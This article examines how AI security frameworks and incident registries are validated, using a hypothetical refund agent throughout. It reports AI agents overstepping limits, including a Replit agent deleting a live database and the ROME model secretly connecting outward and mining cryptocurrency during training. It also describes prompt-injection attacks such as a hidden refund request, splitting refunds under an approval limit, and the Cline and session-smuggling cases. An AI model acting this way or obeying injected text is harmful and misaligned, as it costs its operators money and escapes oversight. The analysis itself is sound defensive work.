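# How AI security and safety frameworks are validated, and how they disclose what they have not tested

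## What does it mean to validate an AI security framework?

An AI security framework is a published set of threats, principles, controls or procedures meant to make AI systems safer or more secure. A control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring a person to approve a payment before it goes out. Standards bodies, non-profit groups, trade associations and AI companies all publish frameworks, and organisations use them to decide what to worry about, what to build and what to demand of suppliers. Few of them could work out the dangers of a new kind of software alone, so they rely on the framework. Its publisher usually offers some reason to trust it, such as the number of experts who contributed, the past incidents it draws on, a table matching it to other standards, or a certificate for those who follow it.

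Validating a framework means gathering evidence that it does what people use it for, and those uses differ. One security team wants a list of dangers to think about, another wants requirements that an auditor can check, and a third expects fewer break-ins. Evidence that supports using a framework as a list of dangers may be worthless for predicting break-ins.

### The main kinds of framework

Threat lists name the ways attackers or accidents can make an AI system harm its owner. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list covers agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending email or running code. Its entries include the hijacking of an agent's behaviour, the misuse of its tools and the abuse of its identity and privileges. OWASP (2025) reported that more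 than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed, and that a review board with members from bodies such as the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. The list also includes remedies. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, one principle behind them is "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task needs.

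MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a much more detailed list called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker is after at that stage, such as stealing passwords) and technique (how the attacker goes about it), and adds mitigations and case studies. Version 2026.07 has sixteen tactics (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly.

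Risk-management guidance is broader and looser. The usual example is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. It is voluntary and applies to any sector. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (policies and responsibilities), map (the setting and its risks), measure, and manage. NIST is now revising it.

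A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, is the main one for AI. A NIST table that pairs the AI RMF with the final draft of that standard lists clauses on assessing AI risks, treating them and assessing the impact of AI systems. An outside assessor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The assessor examines how the organisation works, so the certificate does not apply to any particular model.

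Control catalogues list individual safeguards. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. The matrix has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and comes with a questionnaire where suppliers can record which controls they have in place.

AI developers also write safety frameworks for their own models. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability that a model might reach and the safeguards the company would have in place at each. Unlike the publishers of most documents described here, these developers have to follow the frameworks they publish.

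This guidance is newest for agents. In *Agentic AI Security*, a survey of attacks and defences, Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025) judged that the work of adapting NIST's generative AI guidance to autonomous agents was unfinished. In November 2026 NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems, open for comment until 18 December. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field most needs. A risk-management framework for agents ranked tenth in importance and fourth in cost-effectiveness, while protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. Some of the paper's contributors disclose that they work for firms that sell auditing or agent oversight, so the ranking is not free of commercial interest.

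### A support agent that can pay refunds

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. The agent reads incoming email, looks up the order, decides whether the customer is owed a refund, calls a payment tool to issue it and writes a reply. The shop follows a framework that requires human approval for refunds above a limit, which the shop has set at $200. For larger refunds, the agent prepares the payment, which waits in a queue until a member of staff approves it.

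ATLAS includes a general version of this control, called "Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions". MITRE recommends that a person approve an agent's actions before the agent takes them, with more oversight where the consequences are greater and little for minor, repetitive tasks. It leaves adopters to set the threshold. In a neighbouring entry, MITRE recommends restricting an agent's use of tools once untrusted data has entered the model's context. A support agent's context nearly always contains untrusted data, since almost everything the agent reads comes from strangers.

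The main reason to distrust those strangers is that they may attempt prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content an AI system reads to redirect what it does. Chhabra and colleagues call this the indirect form. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instructions into the prompt. OWASP's definition also covers input from legitimate users that changes the model's behaviour by accident. In mid-2025, the EchoLeak exploit showed that an email containing engineered text could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. An attacker targeting the refund agent might write an ordinary complaint about a broken kettle and add, in white text on a white background, that the shop has already agreed to pay $1,900 to a new card.

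With the approval rule on, that payment should stop in the queue, but the shop could still lose its money. The agent writes the summary that the approver reads, and an agent under an attacker's influence may make the payment look reasonable. The attacker could also ask for ten refunds of $190 to stay below the approval limit.

ATLAS's own case studies include evidence for and against controls of this type. In one, security researchers used a web page to inject a malicious command into the coding tool Cursor. MITRE notes that Cursor asks the user before running the command, which might have stopped the attack. In another, a researcher showed that one click on a malicious link was enough to steal access to OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, and change its settings so that it no longer asked for confirmation.

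### Coverage, conformity and effectiveness

Someone who calls a framework sound may be making any of three claims about it.

A coverage claim is that a framework names the threats or failures that matter. Expert judgement and records of past incidents both support such claims, but the two can disagree. For the 2026 edition of its older list, on applications built on large language models, OWASP (2026) tested experts' views against thousands of real incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on raw incident counts it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would be just as low if injection were rarer than the experts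 believe. The disagreement is about what belongs at the top of a list, so settling it would not show whether a $200 threshold works for the shop.

A conformity claim is a claim that an organisation or product meets stated requirements, which must be definite enough that someone could fail them. ISO/IEC 42001 has such requirements, but the AI RMF does not. NIST warns in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist", so a company that advertises compliance with the AI RMF is claiming to meet a standard for which NIST set no pass criteria. Checking conformity with the refund rule would be fairly easy. An assessor would read the policy, confirm that the setting is on, and check fifty refunds of more than $200 for a staff member's name beside each.

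An effectiveness claim is a claim that using a framework or control reduces harm. It always involves a comparison with the harm that would otherwise have occurred. The shop would need to know its losses from bad refunds with the rule and reasonably estimate its losses without it. When NIST launched the AI RMF, it acknowledged that it did not have this kind of evidence. NIST's *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023) says that evaluations of effectiveness, including ways to measure actual improvements in trustworthiness, "will be part of future NIST activities". NIST's accompanying roadmap proposes bringing in experts in programme evaluation, the study of whether public programmes work.

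ATLAS shows how easily good evidence for one claim could be mistaken for evidence for another. Since September 2025, MITRE has given techniques a maturity grade. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, where testers play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means a real attacker has used it in an actual incident. These grades are useful, and most threat lists offer less. But MITRE grades only the attack techniques, not the mitigations, and it lists no references under the human-approval entry. A reader can learn that criminals have used a technique and which control MITRE recommends against it, but not how often the control succeeds.

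Conforming to a framework doesn't validate it either. The assessor may find a name beside all fifty refunds, but the names would look the same whether staff studied each case for five minutes or clicked "approve" after two seconds because 300 more were in the queue. Low losses don't prove that the framework covers the right threats, because perhaps nobody attacked the shop this year. Another shop might follow no framework and still lose very little because its payment provider only allows refunds to the card that paid.

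Measuring the effect of one control, even well, shows almost nothing about the rest of the framework. If the approval rule halves the shop's losses, for example, the shop has only learned something about approving refunds.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. NIST takes its definition of validation from the quality standard ISO 9000, which calls for objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a "specific intended use or application".

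Verifying the refund rule might take an afternoon. A tester submits refunds of $199, $200 and $201, then one in euros, and checks which ones wait in the queue. If the right ones do, the builders met the specification. Validation takes longer because the shop has to decide what it needs. Presumably it wants to avoid paying fraudsters and to get honest customers their money within a day or two. A rule that sends every large refund to one overworked employee could pass the tester's checks but still let fraud through and make honest customers wait too long.

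The ISO definition ties validation to a "specific intended use", so a framework can only be validated for a particular purpose. OWASP (2025) describes the agentic Top 10 as "globally peer-reviewed", and in the launch announcement Hyrum Anderson, a senior director for AI and security at Cisco, called it a "thoroughly validated foundation" on which to anchor security attention. If the intended use is to help a busy team decide where to look first, wide expert review is reasonable evidence, and Anderson's wording claims little more than that. If a buyer takes "validated" to mean that agents built to the list lose less money, that is a claim about effectiveness, which the review does not support.

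ISO/IEC have a technical specification on the verification and validation of AI systems in final draft, and NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* is an early step towards another standard. Both concern testing AI. A framework is harder to test because it is a document that different organisations apply to different systems in their own way. Two organisations can adopt the same approval control but set the threshold at $50 and $5,000, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

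Publishers and adopters mostly draw on five kinds of evidence, and each would tell the shop something different about its rule.

| Kind of evidence | What it would tell the shop about the $200 approval rule | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Incident mapping: sorting past incidents into a framework's categories and naming the controls that might have stopped them | Agents have gone wrong before in ways that a human approver might have caught. | Coverage |
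| Standards alignment: showing which parts of one framework correspond to parts of another, usually in a table called a crosswalk | The publishers of other frameworks also recommend human approval. | Coverage, and only as agreement among publishers |
| Attack tests before release | In the test set-up, a certain share of the testers' attempts got an improper refund past the rule. | Effectiveness under test conditions |
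| A certificate: a formal statement by an assessor that a defined product or organisation met defined requirements | If the requirements include the rule, the assessor found it in place at the time of the assessment. | Conformity |
| Production data: measurements from the whole deployed system in real use | The shop lost a certain amount to bad refunds with the rule on and, given a fair comparison, would have lost a certain amount more without it. | Effectiveness in that shop |

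## What does mapping past incidents to a framework show?

Incident mapping means sorting past failures into a framework's categories and identifying the missing controls. If every incident has a category and a missing control, the mapping can support a publisher's claim that the framework covers the real threats. The publisher can also claim that following the framework would have prevented the harm, but that is a claim about effectiveness, and incident reports hardly ever contain the evidence for it.

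### From incident reports to prevention claims

An analyst can only collect what somebody chose to publish. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues agent failures and flaws found by searching 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and press reports, but a single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in its main analysis. Companies that publish their flaws are more visible in a collection like this than companies that don't. Successes, such as the online shop's approver rejecting a fake $1,900 refund, barely appear because, as Kumar and colleagues put it, "controls that hold are seldom reported".

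Incident reports also leave out how many systems ran without trouble, so they can't show whether incidents are less common in systems with a given safeguard. Suppose 10,000 shops require human approval for refunds and 500 don't, and a database records refund fraud at 40 of the shops with the rule and 10 of those without it. The fraud rates are 0.4% and 2%, so fraud hits shops with the rule a fifth as often. Someone who saw only the 40 and the 10 could conclude that the rule was useless or harmful.

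The analyst then removes duplicates. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, groups five separate reports about a compromise of the coding tool Cline into one incident. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 of them into others, which left 487 records. Merging requires the analyst to judge what counts as one incident. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 harmful add-ons for the OpenClaw assistant, which an analyst could count as one campaign or as 230 attacks. The registry keeps one record per campaign so that a single prolific attacker doesn't dominate the data, but this gives an attack with thousands of victims the same weight as a flaw that hurt nobody.

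Assigning categories is harder, because the analyst already knows how each incident ended. Analysts can even disagree about whether an event did any harm. In 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues count that as realized harm, which means a real party suffered a consequence. They count the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer. However, the paper they cite for EchoLeak has "real-world" in its title.

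Next the analyst names the missing controls, usually by comparing what the organisation had with what the framework recommends. Oh, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Post-Incident Policy Gap Analysis via Threat-Informed Evidence Mapping*, had a language model do this for one simulated attack, in which someone guessed passwords until one worked. The model compared the organisation's policy with a baseline and found several gaps, including that the policy allowed too many failed logins before locking an account and required password changes too rarely. A stricter lockout could well have stopped the attack, but more frequent password changes probably wouldn't have, because the successful login came shortly after the failed ones. An analyst who counts gaps against the baseline would still count both.

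The last step is to infer that the missing control would have prevented the harm. This is a counterfactual claim, about what would have happened if the control had been in place. Suppose the shop had no approval rule last year and paid twelve fraudulent refunds of more than $200. An incident mapping would count all twelve as prevented by the rule, since they would all have gone to the queue. But if staff had approved half of them, the rule would have stopped only six. If the attackers had noticed the rule and asked for $190 at a time, it might have stopped fewer still. The shop cannot tell from the record of the twelve payments how attentive its staff would have been or how its attackers would have adapted.

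### The Cloud Security Alliance's assessment of its own framework

In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance compared its own Autonomy Levels framework, published at the end of January, with ten past incidents. The framework grades agents from 0 to 5 by how much they do without human direction. The alliance treated the results as validation but also reported gaps. It acknowledged that its claim about prevention was counterfactual and that it was assessing its own framework. Given these limitations, the results support only a modest claim about coverage, that the alliance can use the framework to describe these ten incidents.

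Even for that claim, it matters whether an incident came before or after the framework. A framework's writers may already know about earlier incidents and can shape the categories to fit them, so only later incidents can surprise the writers. The dates of five of the ten are as follows.

| Incident | Dates | Relation to the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Agent session smuggling | In the press by 3 November 2025 | Before |
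| The ROME model's unauthorised network activity | In a paper from December 2025 | Before |
| Malicious OpenClaw add-ons | Found between 27 January and 1 February 2026 | Straddles publication |
| Cline compromise | Flaw introduced 21 December 2025, unauthorised release 17 February 2026 | Began before, ended after |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Still running on 10 February 2026 | Mostly or wholly after |

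Session smuggling is the clearest problem. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious agent could slip hidden instructions into a conversation with another agent. In one demonstration, a research assistant meant to summarise market news got a financial assistant to buy ten shares without the user's consent. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, 2025) reported the attack about three months before the framework came out, but the alliance dates the case to March 2026, after the framework's release. The case was also a proof of concept, and Unit 42 had not seen the attack in the wild. It therefore involved no harm that the framework could have prevented.

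The Cline case shows that whether an incident came after a framework can depend on which date is used. Cline had set up an AI model to sort incoming reports on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and had let the model run commands. Anyone could file a report and use it to try to inject instructions. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how an attacker could then plant files in a shared cache and reach the secret tokens that Cline used to publish its software. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on 1 January. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* traces the initial access to a malicious report filed on 27 January, about two days before the alliance published its framework. The unauthorised release followed on 17 February. The incident would therefore count as new by the date of harm but not by the date of the attack.

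The case also shows that a list of missing controls can leave out controls that were present but failed. Khan went public on 9 February after getting no response, and within 30 minutes Cline removed the vulnerable automation and began replacing its tokens. But someone deleted the wrong token. Staff checked a management page, which showed no active tokens, while the exposed one still worked. Eight days later an outsider used it. The alliance's list does not include this mistake, which would fit awkwardly there because Cline had a procedure for replacing tokens and a check that it had worked, but both failed.

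At least three changes might have stopped the February release: giving the AI model no access to commands, acting on Khan's report in early January, or deleting the right token. Any framework that recommends one of these changes could be credited with preventing the incident. If three frameworks each recommended a different one, all three could receive full credit, and adding up their totals would count one attack as three preventions.

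The agents in *Agents of Chaos* are hard to assign to a level. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted ability to run commands, then let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks. The alliance puts these agents at level 3 to 4 on paper and level 5 in practice. Shapira and colleagues put them at level 2 on a different six-level scale, because the agents could carry out sub-tasks but could not reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. Both labels are defensible because the agents had very broad permissions but kept asking their owners for detailed instructions. A scale based on permission will therefore rate them higher than one based on competence.

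Separating an agent's level on paper from its level in practice is sensible, since many organisations must have agents that can do more than anyone intended. But using this distinction as evidence for the framework may be circular. If an analyst infers an agent's practical level from the damage it did, harmful agents will nearly always appear to have operated above their official level, whether or not the framework is any good. To avoid this, someone would have to rate the agents from their permissions and settings before learning what they did.

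The alliance's summaries also differ from the original accounts. Shapira and colleagues encouraged participants to probe the agents and try to break them, contrary to the alliance's summary of the study. This affects the mapping because failures under deliberate attack call for different controls than failures in ordinary use. The alliance and the developers of ROME, an AI model trained to use tools, also give different names for the model and different explanations for its behavior. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' own report, ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used the developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was prompted or needed for the task. The developers found out because Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the traffic. At least one control therefore worked, which a mapping that looks only for missing controls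 will not record.

Independent assessors would probably have caught some of these errors. Disclosing self-assessment warns readers that such errors are likely but does not correct them.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues used a much larger set of 487 records, covering events disclosed from 2022 until early September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. Somebody suffered real harm in 184 of them (38%), but that share is a weak measure of how dangerous agents are, because it depends on how each event became public. Researchers' demonstrations and responsible disclosures (flaws reported so that they can be fixed) make up 285 records, and only 5 of those involved real harm. The other 202 are attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, and 179 of them did harm. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share would fall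 without anyone being safer.

These incident records can't show that autonomy raises the risk of harm, which matters for any framework built around autonomy. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share with real harm was 8% for simple assistants, 8% for agents that needed approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. But the fully autonomous group contains many more real-world events relative to its size, and the approval group consists almost entirely of researchers' findings. In a separate check on the full catalogue, Kumar and colleagues reweighted the groups to the same mix of sources. The shares were then 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, and no longer rose steadily with autonomy. Autonomy may still raise the risk, since some of the reweighted figures rest on very few cases.

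Only 2 of the 25 records in the approval group involved real harm, but the online shop can't conclude from this that approval works well. Those two were the only records in the group that came from real-world events, and the other 23 were researchers' demonstrations and disclosures. The registry has no count of approval-gated agents in use, so two harmful events could mean that approval works well or that few companies had such agents.

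Kumar and colleagues also mapped their records to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. They judged 36 records to be outside its scope, mostly failures of perception and planning in systems that are not generative AI. The remaining 451 all fitted at least one category. Leaving out the 36 is reasonable, since OWASP did not write the list for such systems, but the 100% coverage applies to 93% of the catalogue.

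The fit is also partly a result of how they assigned the categories, and the paper states that "coverage is not independent validation". They used written rules to assign categories to records that met certain conditions, and 175 of the 451 records got their categories from those rules alone. A record could have several categories, and the average was 2.14. One person made or settled the original labels, and a second person could see those labels while reviewing every record, so the registry has no measure of whether independent coders would agree.

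Kumar and colleagues are just as firm that the registry does not measure whether controls work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain nothing about how any control performed. The other 97 are a poor sample, because a control is more likely to make the news when it fails. The registry has no count of the agents that ran safely, and no comparison systems that differed only in the control in question. The tools each agent had access to are listed as unknown for every entry. Kumar and colleagues therefore rule out using the registry to rank vendors, estimate failure rates or make causal claims about controls.

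Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, and that this is a conflict of interest in collecting and coding the data. A correction process independent of the employer was planned but not yet running when they froze the dataset. Such a company gains from a long and alarming list of agent failures, so the choice of which incidents to include deserves some suspicion. Their refusal to claim that controls work, or that the harm rate reflects real risk, is easier to trust because it goes against the employer's interest.

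### Why a perfect fit is weak evidence

Even with flawless coding, a score of 451 out of 451 would not tell a buyer much. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it was more likely under the first. A likelihood ratio puts a number on this. To get it, divide the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

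odds after = odds before × (probability of a perfect fit if the framework is informative ÷ probability of a perfect fit if it is merely vague)

An informative framework makes distinctions that could leave some incidents out, whereas a vague one has categories broad enough to fit anything. Suppose an informative framework has a 90% chance of fitting every incident in a collection, and a vague one is certain to. The likelihood ratio for a perfect fit is then 0.9. Someone who started at even odds would lower their probability that the framework is informative from 50% to about 47% after seeing every incident fit.

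A perfect fit does provide evidence that a framework isn't a specific list of the wrong threats. If such a list had only a 5% chance of fitting every incident, and an informative framework had a 90% chance, a perfect fit would turn even odds into 18 to 1 in favor of the informative framework (0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18). A good fit can therefore give some reassurance to a buyer who mainly fears that the publisher missed whole classes of threat, but not to one who fears that the categories are too loose to guide anyone.

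Some of OWASP's categories are broad, at least as the registry applies them. One covers an agent that uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges, and another covers an agent that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope. Together, these two could cover a large share of what an agent might do wrong. That breadth suits a list meant to help people think of dangers, because gaps between the entries would make it less useful. But it also means that finding a category for every incident is only weak evidence for the framework.

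Predictions that could easily fail provide more informative evidence. For example, a publisher could predict which category will contain the most incidents over the next six months. Suppose there are ten categories, and a vague framework would be right one time in ten while an informative one would be right half the time. A correct prediction would then have a likelihood ratio of 5, which would give a buyer better evidence than a perfect fit to hundreds of old incidents.

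### A stronger test

A better method would borrow from how researchers test forecasts. The publisher would first freeze the framework, the rules for assigning categories, and the controls it recommends for each category. Freezing the list alone is not enough. The registry's rules for applying OWASP's list came later than the list, and a coder who can adjust the rules after seeing the incidents can make almost any list fit.

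The test would then use only incidents that began after the freeze. The Cline case shows why the rule has to specify "began" and why a neutral party should check the dates against original sources. The registry would be a useful starting point because its record numbers are permanent, its maintainers review it weekly, and they keep later additions separate from the frozen dataset.

Coders with no stake in the framework would each categorize the incidents separately, working from a factual account of each one, and could answer "none of these." For an autonomy framework, they would rate each agent's level of autonomy from its permissions before reading what went wrong.

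They would also code the same incidents with a rival framework, which could be a serious competitor or a deliberately empty one with three categories, such as "someone attacked the system", "the system made a mistake" and "a person misused it". If the empty framework fits the incidents just as well, fit is not evidence of quality. The real framework would then need to do better on a harder test, such as whether different coders using it identify the same missing control.

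Finally, the test would include attacks that failed because a control held, so that an analyst could begin to estimate how effective controls are. For example, an analyst might compare 30 shops that lost money to an injected refund request with 30 that faced the same kind of attack and lost nothing. If 6 of the shops that lost money had an approval rule and 24 didn't, their odds of having the rule are 6 to 24, or 0.25. If 18 of the unharmed shops had it and 12 didn't, their odds are 18 to 12, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 1.5, or about 0.17, so the odds of having had the rule were a sixth as high among the shops that lost money. With only the 30 losses, the analyst would know that most victims lacked the rule, but not whether most other shops lacked it too.

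Even then, the result would need careful interpretation, because shops that adopt an approval rule may also choose stricter payment providers, and shops that stop an attack may never notice it. *Agents of Chaos* shows that successes can be recorded, at least in a laboratory. Besides eleven cases of failure, Shapira and colleagues describe five unsuccessful attempts, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email. Those five cases are evidence more of agents behaving well than of controls working, but a database that also recorded when controls worked would be far more useful than one that recorded only failures.

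### Finding omissions and designing tests

Despite these weaknesses, incident mapping is good at finding what a framework has left out. One well-documented incident that fits no category is enough to refute a claim of complete coverage. The method works best when the person using it is looking for incidents that don't fit, and the gaps the alliance reported are more useful to its readers than the matches.

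Mapping can also expose gaps in testing. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. In some, agents ran destructive commands or published things without being told to. Security tests usually start with an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a widely known benchmark, and found that every InjecAgent case did. The shop should therefore also test how its refund agent handles ordinary faults, such as whether it pays again if the payment tool times out halfway through a $150 refund. The approval rule won't catch the second payment, because each one is under $200.

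Incidents can also suggest tests that few people would think of otherwise. After its token failure, Cline changed its procedure so that staff must check the credential itself, for example by testing that it no longer works, rather than rely only on a management page. The shop could test its payment system the same way, by revoking the agent's access and then trying to issue a $1 refund with the old credentials.

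## What does alignment with other standards show?

Publishers usually show alignment with other standards in a crosswalk, a table that compares a framework with other documents but not with past incidents. A crosswalk can help an organisation that meets one standard see how much of a second it already meets. Publishers also cite alignment as evidence that a framework covers the right threats or reduces harm, but it is much weaker evidence for those claims than for conformity.

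### What a link in a crosswalk can mean

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes how NIST maps cybersecurity and privacy documents to one another. The mapper first writes down who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of item it compares, in which direction, and how complete it should be. The mapper then chooses a way to describe relationships and works through the items pair by pair. Mappers often skip the first step, so users have to guess what a link means.

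The simplest kind of link records only that two items are related. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a standard that links its "Identity Governance" control to "Account Management" in NIST's main catalogue of security controls. The two could be equivalent, one could be a component or a prerequisite of the other, or they could merely overlap. A user has to read both documents to find out which, so the link saves only a little time.

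A more exact style uses five relationships from set theory. Suppose the online shop already has staff approve every refund above $200 and wants to know whether this satisfies a rule in another framework.

| Relationship of the shop's rule to the other rule | The other rule | Does the shop already meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | No refund above $200 goes out until a member of staff approves it. | Yes |
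| Superset (broader) | Staff approve every refund above $1,000. | Yes |
| Subset (narrower) | Staff approve every refund above $50. | Only for refunds above $200 |
| Intersects (overlapping) | Staff approve every refund to a new card. | Only for refunds above $200 |
| No relationship | The shop encrypts stored card details. | No |

A simple crosswalk could mark the first four rows as "related", although the shop would fail an audit on two of them. Blank cells are ambiguous too, because a blank may mean that the mapper left out a weak relationship. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relationships, since a table full of tenuous ones would be useless.

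In NIST's set-theory style, the mapper also states whether two items are similar in wording, meaning or results. The rules "staff review every refund above $200 before payment" and "staff review every refund above $200 after payment" differ by one word, and both would fit under a heading such as "human oversight". But if an attacker gets the agent to issue a fake $1,900 refund, the first rule holds the money for review, while under the second the money is gone before anyone looks. A shop that reviews refunds only after payment could use a loose crosswalk to claim that it meets the first rule.

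Careful mappings save work. If two standards contain equal rules on refund approval, the shop can show both assessors the same fifty approved refunds. Mappings also give people a shared vocabulary, so a supplier who writes "human in the loop" and a customer who writes "approval gate" can find out whether they mean the same thing. NIST publishes mappings in a standard format through the programme described in *National OLIR Program* (2024), so each organisation doesn't have to make its own.

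### Checking a mapping

Most pairs of frameworks have no official mapping to check against, so two people usually map the same controls separately and compare results. The share of controls they agree on can be misleading. If 60% of controls belong in one category, someone who puts every control there without reading any of them will still agree with a correct mapping 60% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

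kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept to their usual proportions. Suppose two analysts sort controls into "prevention" and "other", and each puts 85% in "prevention". By chance, both would choose "prevention" for about 72% of controls (0.85 × 0.85) and "other" for about 2% (0.15 × 0.15), or about 75% in total. If they actually agree on 85% of controls, kappa is (0.85 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

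Many organisations now use language models to do the mapping. In *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Voicu (2026) warns that 85% accuracy can hide a kappa of 0.4 and calls that kappa "near-random". The warning is right, but "near-random" is too harsh. In the example above, the analysts disagreed on 15 of 100 controls, 40% fewer than the 25 expected from random labelling. That level of agreement may still be too low for an audit, especially if the 15 are the controls that matter most.

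Voicu proposed five tests and tried them on a model that sorted 20 controls from the alliance's AI Controls Matrix by their role in managing risk. The categories came from another framework, FAIR-CAM, which separates controls that prevent, detect or respond to losses from those that support decisions or keep other controls working.

| Test | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Whether the model agrees with a human expert | Pass: kappa of 0.847 |
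| Consistency | Whether its labels exist and fit together in the target framework | Pass: no violations of 82 rules |
| Convergent validity | Whether its mapping matches one reached through published crosswalks | Fail: 7 of 11 controls matched, kappa of 0.463 |
| Adversarial discrimination | Whether it can tell apart controls with similar wording but different jobs | Fail: 3 of 8 pairs |
| Stability and sensitivity | Whether a label survives rewording and changes when the meaning does | Marginal: 79% survived rewording, and the model caught every change of meaning |

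The failures are more informative than the passes because they show that the model had trouble separating controls that assess a threat from controls that resist it. If the shop relied on such a mapping, it could believe it was blocking emails with hidden instructions when it was only measuring how many it received. Eight pairs are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%.

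The pass on coherence is weaker evidence than it appears. Voicu's own standard is that a model should agree with people as closely as people agree with each other, but the trial had only one human rater, so there was no agreement between people to compare with. Voicu also reports a kappa of 0.924 across four raters, but three of them were runs of the same model, and agreement among those runs raises the figure even when the model is wrong.

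The failure on convergent validity may also be due to the comparison method rather than the model. The comparison mapped the AI Controls Matrix to a third framework and that framework to FAIR-CAM, but overlaps do not carry across a chain of mappings. For example, a rule on refunds above $200 overlaps with a rule on refunds to new cards, which overlaps with a rule on refunds under $50, but the first and last rules have nothing in common. Equal and subset relationships do carry across, so a chain of crosswalks is reliable only if the mappers recorded which kind of link they meant.

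### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, following certain standards has legal effect. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write these "harmonised standards". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it then reviews each one against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a high-risk AI system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A regulator can still challenge the company, but has to show what is wrong.

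So far companies can use only one such standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286 in July 2026. It sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, says the standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision on it appeared in the Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with an update from 21 October 2026, says the rest are still being developed. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on risk management, logging, transparency and human oversight. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was also a draft when it went to national members for comment in May.

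The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists late standards among the delays that made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption.

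The Act classifies software for screening job applicants as high-risk. A company that sells such software and conforms to EN 18286 gains the presumption for its quality management, but not for human oversight or cybersecurity. If it instead meets ISO/IEC 42001, it can use a crosswalk to EN 18286 to see which work it has already done, but the crosswalk cannot give it the presumption.

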